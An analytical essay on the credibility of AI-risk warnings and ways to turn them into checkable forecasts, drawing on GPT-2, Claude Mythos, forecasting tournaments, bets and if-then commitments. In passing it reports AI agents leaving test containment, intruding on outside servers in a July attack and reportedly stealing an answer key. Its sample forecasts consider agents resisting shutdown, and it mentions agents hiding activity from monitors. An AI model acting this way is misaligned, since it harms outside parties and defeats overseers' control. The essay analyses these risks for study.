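OpenAI released a larger version of GPT-2 in May and the full model in November. By then it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse", though it conceded that it couldn't know of every threat. Its partners had shown that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. The feared wave of abuse therefore didn't come in the nine months when people were watching for it. It didn't come after November either, when anyone could use the full model, so OpenAI can't take much credit for preventing it. The record also doesn't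 fit the theory that the warning was just a publicity stunt, because other groups were cautious too. According to OpenAI's six-month follow-up, Hugging Face decided not to release the large GPT-2 model, and researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI held back the large versions of their similar model, GROVER.

Seven years later, the GPT-2 episode was still hurting the credibility of the people involved. In April 2026 Anthropic, whose founders include several people who worked on GPT-2, withheld its Claude Mythos Preview model because it was good at hacking. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* opens by attributing the "too dangerous" phrase to OpenAI. After Anthropic released a version with safeguards, Marcus cited what he called the "GPT-2 is too dangerous to release blog post" in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* as proof that the same people had done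 this before.

Yet well-informed people took the new alarm seriously despite the old one, because this time there was evidence. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* reports that the UK AI Security Institute found the model succeeded 73 percent of the time at expert-level hacking tasks that no model could complete before April 2025. The Decoder quotes the developer Simon Willison as saying that calling a model too dangerous is a great way to build buzz, but that he expected the caution was warranted in this case.

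### How much trust should a quiet year cost?

When someone correctly estimates a 10 percent risk of disaster, no disaster will happen nine times out of ten. This is the best defence of people whose warnings haven't come true, and likelihood ratios show how strong it is. Suppose a listener thinks it equally likely that a warner is right about the risk and that the true risk is only 1 percent. The table shows how confident the listener should still be in the warner if nothing happens, for different probabilities the listener might have taken the warning to mean. The last column assumes three separate dangers with the same stated risk.

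| Probability the listener heard | After one quiet outcome | After three |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 48% | 43% |
| 50% | 34% | 11% |
| 90% | 9% | 0.1% |

A warner who says "10 percent" and is understood loses almost no credibility the first time the event doesn't happen. If the same person says "could" to mean 10 percent, many listeners will hear 50 percent, the most common answer among the intelligence analysts Wark surveyed. Those listeners' confidence in the warner should then fall to 34 percent after the event fails to happen once, and to 11 percent after three times.

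Scott Alexander also argues that earlier failed alarms are not a reason to dismiss all caution. In his example, a doctor raises the dose of an experimental drug step by step, worrying each time that it may be too much, and the patient is fine every time. It would be foolish to conclude that the drug is safe at any dose, and Alexander thinks people make this mistake when they laugh at those who worried about each larger AI model.

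The next step can become riskier even as a run of harmless steps makes the overall warning less likely to be true. Suppose a warner is 90 percent sure that AI will become dangerous at one of the next ten jumps in computing power, with each jump equally likely to be the one. The chance that the first jump is dangerous is 9 percent. After five harmless jumps, the warner should be only 82 percent sure that any of the ten is dangerous, but the chance for the sixth has risen to 16 percent. Someone who has stopped listening by then is ignoring the warning when the next jump is riskier than the first one was.

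This argument doesn't excuse every warner. On the same numbers, one who is still 90 percent sure after five harmless jumps has ignored evidence, and one who said before each jump that it would probably end in disaster was wrong five times. The argument also depends on having a good reason to expect danger in the first place. We know that almost any drug is harmful at some dose, but people disagree about whether AI is like that. A sceptic who began with a 5 percent chance that any of the ten jumps was dangerous should lower it to 2.6 percent after five harmless ones, and would put the risk of the sixth at about half a percent, the same as at the start.

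### When people heed a warning

A warning can also prevent the disaster it predicts. In the 1990s, programmers warned that computers that stored years as two digits would fail on January 1, 2000. Companies and governments spent years repairing their software, little went wrong on the day, and many people now remember the "Y2K bug" as a panic. Suppose a disaster has a 10 percent chance of happening without precautions and a 2 percent chance with them. If people take the precautions, the disaster probably won't happen, and its absence is hardly any evidence against the original 10 percent estimate.

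Anyone who warns of an imaginary danger can also use this defence, so it needs support. The warner should have said beforehand that the risk depended on what people did, and people must then have done something that could reduce it. Ideally there should also be a comparison, such as organisations that skipped the repairs and suffered for it. Supporters of the 2023 pause letter can't use the defence, because the pause never took place. They have to rely on the letter having set no date, which protects them from refutation but also means that the years since without a catastrophe can't count in their favour.

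### A warning with 150 million views

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote on X that AI developers "earnestly believe" their technology could kill everyone by 2030. He added that neither company was acting responsibly. By the time Fortune published a critical commentary two days later, more than 150 million people had viewed the post.

Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, called Coxon's post vague and without proof. Coxon named no project that someone could stop, published no emails, described no occasion when managers overrode a warning, and proposed no law. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused Coxon of "vagueposting and fomenting fear". Forlini did give Coxon credit for giving up Anthropic shares and for making it easier for other researchers to speak.

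The complaint is much stronger against the post's claim that "Neither company is acting responsibly" than against its statement about what AI developers believe. The first is an accusation about the past, so an insider who makes it should be able to give at least one example, unless a legal duty prevents it. Anyone can check the second by asking developers, and Anthropic's head of alignment promptly agreed with it, putting the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent. That reply was more precise than the post, though "above 10 percent" could still mean anything from 11 to 99 percent.

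Forlini's headline also shows how quickly a claim can change. Coxon reported what AI developers believe could happen, and the headline presented this as his own claim. He plainly shares the fear, so the change is smaller than the one to OpenAI's claim in 2019, but people in 2031 will probably remember the headline.

The post reached a wide audience, and its vagueness may have helped. It came weeks after the July attack, when the public was ready to listen, and its popularity also fits Rode and Fischbeck's finding that forecasts without stated uncertainty spread further. But the post lost the respect of some of the journalists it needed to keep covering the story, and it missed the chance to tell officials what to change. As Forlini observes, a more specific post might already have led to action.

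If a warning names a precise date and the date passes without a catastrophe, everyone can see that the warning failed, and critics can quote it for years. The damage is limited if the warner gave a probability, and only someone who risks such a visible failure can earn much credit for being right. People who give vague warnings lose credibility more slowly, but they have no obvious way to regain it.

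Claiming too much after an incident is probably the worst of the three, because people can already check the facts. Anyone who built an argument on the early story that the July agents were stealing an answer key had to abandon it within weeks. A false account of a past event looks careless or dishonest, whereas a failed forecast can be bad luck. It also makes people harder to persuade after the next incident, even if the next account is accurate.

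### Does vague reassurance cost as much?

One tornado study that Lim and colleagues review found that both false alarms and missed tornadoes reduced trust in the US National Weather Service. In the road experiment, however, participants trusted the computer that missed 11 of 18 freezing nights about as much as the one that missed 2, though they followed the less accurate computer's advice less.

People who dismiss rare dangers may never lose credibility for it. If five independent dangers each have a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster, someone who says "it will be fine" every time has a 59 percent chance of a perfect record. And if a danger they dismissed causes human extinction, nobody will be alive to judge them for the mistake.

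Some people also risk little by raising an alarm. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that it is rare for any organisation "to suffer commercial detriment by predicting calamity". Peter Swire of the Georgia Institute of Technology added that security officers and the companies that sell to them have a rational incentive to stress the worst that could happen. Sceptics can reasonably discount their warnings because they have something to gain, and can discount an AI company's reassurances for the same reason.

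But in the same article both experts offered reassurances that nobody could grade. Martin said that Mythos was "unlikely to prove to be the end of the world", but gave no number or date. Swire said that the expected harm was likely to be far lower than worst-case scenarios suggest, which is true of almost any danger, because an average is lower than the worst case. Both thought Mythos a significant advance, and they may well have been right about it. But Coxon's critics demanded evidence, while nobody in the article asked Martin or Swire for any.

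## How could predictors be brought to make checkable claims?

Asking people like Martin and Swire for numbers and dates would be a start, but a precise forecast is useful only if its outcome would change somebody's mind about the larger danger. A warner and a sceptic could each forecast next year's chip sales to the dollar and learn almost nothing about whether AI will cause a catastrophe.

### Finding questions worth asking

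A conditional tree starts from a distant outcome and works back to earlier events that would make it more or less likely. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Forecasting Research Institute built such trees for AI. In interviews of about an hour, 21 experts and three superforecasters first estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. They then named plausible earlier events that would change this estimate a lot, usually for 2030, 2050 and 2070. Staff turned the answers into 75 precise questions and checked each draft for cases where a yes or no answer would be misleading.

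One question is whether, by 2030, AI systems in any country will do one of several things, such as keeping at least 5 percent of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. This is much narrower than "AI will take over", but people on both sides could check it.

Eight skilled forecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how its outcome would change their forecast of extinction. These estimates give the value of information of asking whether the event will happen, which is how much a person expects to learn from the answer. One way to calculate it is with the Brier score. Suppose someone puts extinction at 10 percent and thinks an event has a 20 percent chance of happening. They would raise their estimate to 30 percent if it happened and lower it to 5 percent if it didn't. Their expected Brier score for extinction is 0.09 now and 0.08 once the answer is known,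 so the question removes 11 percent of the uncertainty. A question about an event that would raise the estimate to 90 percent, but has only one chance in a thousand of happening, removes less than 1 percent.

On average, the tree questions due by 2030 were nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. The best tree question, whether AI causes large-scale deaths by 2050 and the response is ineffectual, would remove about 6 percent of a forecaster's uncertainty, compared with 0.28 percent for the best question from the websites.

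The method finds much better questions, but even the best leaves most of the uncertainty unresolved, as the best crux did in the 2023 adversarial collaboration. The comparison also relies on eight people's quick guesses about how they would change their minds, which nobody can check before the events are due. To make the process less expensive, McCaslin and colleagues suggest shorter interviews, fewer questions and help from AI models. Metaculus now lets anyone forecast four of the most informative questions and say how each answer would change their forecast of extinction.

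### Panels and yearly surveys

People also have to be willing to answer good questions publicly and repeatedly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends forecasting tournaments on milestones 6 to 24 months away, because nobody can build a track record by predicting the arrival of human-level AI itself.

The Forecasting Research Institute began surveying its standing panel, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), in June 2025 and plans to continue every month through 2028. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in 2026 it repeated a question for the first time, about AI's effect on society by 2040. The old answers stay on file, which guards against hindsight bias.

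Even specialists can make mistakes in wording. In comments on *Introducing LEAP* (2025), readers objected that the institute had presented some answers as the probabilities of different scenarios, although the question hadn't asked for probabilities. One reader compared this to confusing a candidate's predicted 55 percent share of the vote with a 55 percent chance of winning. The institute corrected its report.

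AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, runs a yearly survey open to anyone. The first survey closed in January 2025 with 421 respondents, according to AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025). Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the results.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Value given in the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
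| Share of Cybench hacking tasks solved | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Share of FrontierMath problems solved | 2% | 40% | 41% |
| Share of SWE-bench Verified coding tasks solved | 55% | 88% | 81% |
| Yearly rate of revenue at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

Three quarters of the respondents gave more than a 10 percent chance that AI able to do every human job would lead to something extremely bad, such as extinction. The group underestimated both revenue and hacking ability, although critics might expect people with such views to exaggerate progress. It overestimated how much the public would worry. Cotra, who came third, reports on Planned Obsolescence that her forecasts were somewhat too high on the tests and much too low on revenue.

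The survey provides little evidence about which camp is right about catastrophe. Respondents who expected AI to match humans at every job by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later. A longer record may separate such groups, but it takes years to build. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on existential risks with 169 participants. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds that experts and superforecasters did equally well overall on the 38 questions settled by mid-2025. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, we will have to wait for the 2030 results to learn whether the people who are most accurate over five to eight years hold different views of the long-run danger.

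### Betting on the end of the world

A bet gives people a reason to say only what they believe, but ordinary bets on extinction don't work. A pessimist who wins can't collect, so no stake is large enough to make the bet worth taking, and an optimist can offer any odds without ever having to pay.

In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan bet Eliezer Yudkowsky that AI wouldn't end the world by January 1, 2030. Yudkowsky couldn't collect after the world ended, so Caplan paid him $100 in advance (Caplan 2017). Yudkowsky will owe $200, adjusted for inflation, if Caplan wins. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth" on that date, so nobody will need a panel to decide.

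The bet will have a clear outcome, but it is weak evidence of what either man believes. Doubling $100 in 13 years means earning 5.5 percent a year, and Caplan calls the deal mainly a bet that interest rates after inflation stay below that. The economist Scott Sumner called it just a loan, since a mortgage would also go unpaid if the world ended. A pessimist who can borrow from a bank at 2 percent above inflation should therefore choose the bank, however likely doom is. If Caplan could earn 2 percent elsewhere, he should accept the deal at any probability of doom below about 35 percent. Yudkowsky said that he had proposed the bet half in jest, to exploit Caplan's remarkable record of winning bets, and that it didn't necessarily reflect a strong view.

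*Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) announced a second wager, in which Greg Colbourn received $250 and will owe $500 plus inflation on the same date. This is equivalent to a loan at about 19 percent interest a year. Caplan argues that people who expected doom would borrow heavily to enjoy their last years. This argument is weaker than it seems, because someone who puts doom at 30 percent still has a 70 percent chance of having to repay. Colbourn also has a larger bet, and explains in the comments on *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€* that the sum has to be significant to show how serious the worry is. These bets can signal that a predictor is sincere, but they are a poor measure of the probability he assigns to doom.

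A reader of Caplan's 2017 post described a cleverer bet. The reader paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008 and will get $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if somebody builds an unaligned superintelligent AI and the world survives. This bet tests Yudkowsky's central claim directly and doesn't depend on a date.

If people bet on economic change rather than extinction, the winner can be alive to collect, but the bet can take a long time to settle. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan sums up their disagreement, then dismisses the summary as "vague poetry". Under the terms of the bet, Karnofsky wins $5,000 if, by the end of 2044, AI has changed the world enough to meet at least one of several conditions, such as a fourfold rise in world output. Caplan decides whether it is plausible that AI has done so, so Karnofsky has to trust him a good deal.

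### A disagreement that shrank to a mathematics contest

Paul Christiano and Yudkowsky tried to find something they could test sooner. After a long exchange in 2021 about how AI would develop, they settled on whether an AI could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave this an 8 percent chance and Yudkowsky at least 16 percent.

In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano stated in advance how strongly each outcome would count as evidence. A gold medal would favour Yudkowsky by a factor of 2, and no gold would favour Christiano by a factor of about 1.1 (0.92 / 0.84). Christiano also expected a gold medal to raise his probability that AI would transform the world by 2040 from 25 to perhaps 40 percent, and that of a "hard takeoff", a very rapid jump to far more powerful AI, from 30 to perhaps 50 percent.

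OpenAI and Google announced gold-medal results in July 2025, as *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* recounts, and Christiano agreed that the answer was yes. The wording could still have caused trouble, because there were three versions of the condition. Yudkowsky had spoken of the "technical capability" existing by the end of 2025, while the official challenge they started from required developers to publish the AI before the contest. On *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a Manifold market about the forecast, Christiano had to argue for a third version, which required only that somebody had built the AI before the contest.

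Even so, much of the larger disagreement remained. Christiano had said in advance that the result would bear little on deep facts about intelligence, or on whether progress is continuous in areas where many people are already working. He and Yudkowsky had also looked for events that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely, but found no clean disagreement that would resolve "before the end of days". After the result, one reader wrote that they had "lost track of what the actual generating models of this disagreement were".

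Predictors can state in advance how an answer to a question would change their minds, which takes a few minutes. The practice is worth copying because it stops those who turn out to be wrong from dismissing the question afterwards, and those who turn out to be right from claiming that it settled everything.

### Predicting other forecasters

Reciprocal scoring is meant to reward careful forecasts on questions that nobody can settle. The organiser divides skilled forecasters into two groups that can't communicate and pays each person for coming close to the other group's median forecast. If everyone expects the other group to work hard and answer honestly, the best strategy is to do the same.

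*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) first tested the idea on questions whose answers could be checked. Its 1,284 participants forecast ten quantities, such as temperatures and COVID-19 cases, about four weeks ahead. Some could win a prize for matching the facts, others for matching a panel of superforecasters, and the rest knew that nobody would score them. The median scores, where lower is better, were −0.53 for the first group, −0.52 for the second and −0.34 for the third. Predicting the superforecasters therefore worked about as well as predicting the facts, although slightly worse on a second measure. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) points out that this wasn't quite reciprocal scoring, because the participants were predicting a separate panel of experts, not one another.

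The second test was closer to the real method. In summer 2020, two teams of about a dozen forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 and how 13 policies would change the number. The teams ranked the policies in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83, but this agreement did not make their forecasts of deaths accurate. Their pooled forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, and the actual number was nearly 379,000. For 2021 they forecast about 110,000, but 317,000 people had died by the end of September.

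The method can also penalise forecasters for using information that the other group lacks. An OpenAI employee who had seen agents using a message board in May 2026 would have had a reason to forecast as if it hadn't happened. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams, so that someone in the other group probably has the same information, but that can't help much with company secrets.

Consensus is an especially doubtful guide to AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that superforecasters and the general public underestimated the previous 18 months of progress the most. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI forecasters also underestimate AI progress, though they now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions. In the summer of 2026, top forecasters gave only a 5 percent chance that AI would solve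 a Millennium Prize problem that year. It did, and reciprocal scoring would have rewarded people for sharing the forecasters' mistake.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that in the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters who were best at predicting other people's forecasts put the risk of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 0.4 percent, while the worst put it at 7 percent. This is weak evidence that the lower number is right. The best predictors may have understood their opponents' arguments better, but people with typical opinions also find it easier to guess what is typical.

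In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock also want to use the method to judge which questions and explanations are most useful. This use seems safer, since what skilled people find informative is a matter of opinion.

### Promises written in advance

AI companies make a different kind of checkable statement when they adopt if-then commitments, which are promises to take a specified action if a model has a specified capability. A company might promise, for instance, not to release a model that can help a novice make a biological weapon until certain protections are in place. The company has to say what would count as dangerous and what it would do about it, but it doesn't have to predict when such a model will arrive.

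OpenAI's 2023 safety framework had thresholds of this kind, with four levels of risk in four areas, and AI Digest used them in its survey. Respondents gave a 30 percent chance that the company would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high in 2025, and it did. They gave a 40 percent chance of the same change for persuasion, but nobody could score that forecast because OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025. A company that writes the threshold, runs the test and can delete the category has a lot of control over whether its warning comes true. It would have less control if outsiders kept a copy of the original wording and the company promised to report against it for a fixed period.

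STREAM, a 2025 standard for reporting tests of dangerous abilities, recommends that a company that concludes a model is safe enough should also state what evidence would have changed its conclusion. Such a statement would improve almost any reassurance about AI. For example, OpenAI could have written in spring 2026 that it would no longer consider its tests contained if an agent reached the internet without permission. What its staff saw in late May would then have met that condition, six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

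A statement like this is most useful when the company writes it before testing, because afterwards the company can easily choose a condition that the results don't meet.

### A vague warning, rewritten

The warning "AI agents will soon escape our control" leaves open what an escape is, how bad it would be and when it would happen. The table turns it into five claims that a warner and a sceptic could both sign in December 2026. Each claim covers only events in which agents do something nobody ordered them to do. The numbers are invented, though the sceptic's last figure takes account of a real forecast. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), experts put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 at 0.3 percent. A claim limited to agents acting without orders should be no more likely than that.

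| Claim and deadline | Source | Borderline rule | Warner | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. During 2027, agents from at least two developers run commands on outsiders' servers without permission | Statement by a developer, victim or government | Tests with safeguards off count; so do cases discovered by June 30, 2028 | 90% | 75% |
| 2. By the end of 2028, one such intrusion costs outsiders $100 million | Court, insurer or government estimate | Use the median estimate; ignore share prices | 45% | 10% |
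| 3. By the end of 2028, agents keep running for seven days after their developer tries to stop them | Report by an outside investigator | Copies count; days before anyone noticed do not | 30% | 4% |
| 4. By the end of 2030, agents kill 1,000 people in one incident | Official death toll and inquiry | Company carelessness doesn't disqualify it; three graders named in advance settle disputes about cause | 15% | 1% |
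| 5. By the end of 2030, agents kill more than 10 percent of humanity | Any surviving public authority | Same as claim 4 | 8% | 0.2% |

Under these rules, the July attack would count toward the first claim, although it involved only one developer. It would not meet the second, because nobody has documented losses on that scale, or the third, because OpenAI shut the agents down.

If only the first claim comes true, the warner's average Brier score over the five claims is 0.066 and the sceptic's is 0.015, so the sceptic does better even though agents broke into other people's computers. If the second claim also comes true, the warner scores 0.086 and the sceptic 0.175. Neither can count a small break-in as a victory for the whole warning, and the sceptic can't dismiss a $100 million one.

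The first claim does little to separate the two views, since it favours the warner by a factor of only 1.2 if it comes true. It is useful mainly because both people agree it is likely, so neither can cite another break-in as a victory. The third would separate the views far better, with a ratio of 7.5. The last is included so that readers know what the warner fears, and nobody should expect to grade it as a yes.

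The word "permission" is still somewhat vague, since an instruction to "get the data however you can" comes close to an order. While drafting, the two people might also find that they agree about the first three claims and differ only on the last two, which would be useful to know before the next incident.

### Who would agree to this?

Precise predictions mainly benefit careful people who are not yet famous, because strangers can then tell them apart from people who are merely confident. They also help readers and officials. A well-known commentator with a loyal audience, or a company with a product to sell, has less to gain and a reputation to lose. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* says its team found it useful to record forecasts and later compare them with events, but people who already like being scored are the easiest to persuade to do this.

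The first person to make a checkable claim also takes a risk alone. If a warner gives five numbers and the sceptic gives none, only the warner can turn out to be wrong. People who control a platform can fix this by asking both to answer the same questions at the same time.

An editor could ask everyone interviewed about AI risk, including those who play it down, what they expect to see by the end of next year that people who disagree with them don't expect, and how likely it is. The answer would fit in two sentences. The editor would then have to print the probability next to the claim and return to both a year later, even if nothing dramatic had happened.

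Conference hosts could have every speaker submit sealed forecasts for a list like the one above, then open the next year's session with the results. Funders could pay for the slow work of writing questions, as Open Philanthropy did for the conditional trees. Funders who ask grant applicants for forecasts should choose the questions themselves, because applicants would otherwise pick nearly certain events. They should also avoid tying money to a good score after one year, because that would reward luck.

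A more serious objection is that easily measured events will crowd out the ones that matter, and there is some evidence for this. In McCaslin and colleagues' comparison, harms caused by AI made up 20 percent of the topics in the expert questions but only 7 percent of those on the websites, where nearly half concerned the speed of progress. About half of AI Digest's survey was about test scores, and Epoch AI notes that respondents did better on those than on real-world effects. Similarly, Karger and colleagues write that forecasting tournaments in general tend to be either rigorous or relevant to decisions.

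The conditional trees show that a question can be precise without being trivial, though writing such questions takes considerable work. But some fears are very hard to measure, such as the fear that agents will learn to hide what they are doing. A warner shouldn't have to replace that fear with a forecast about test scores. They can state it plainly, admit that no published statistic tracks it, and name an experiment that would bear on it, such as a test of how many hidden agents a company's monitors catch. A sceptic can then predict the catch rate.
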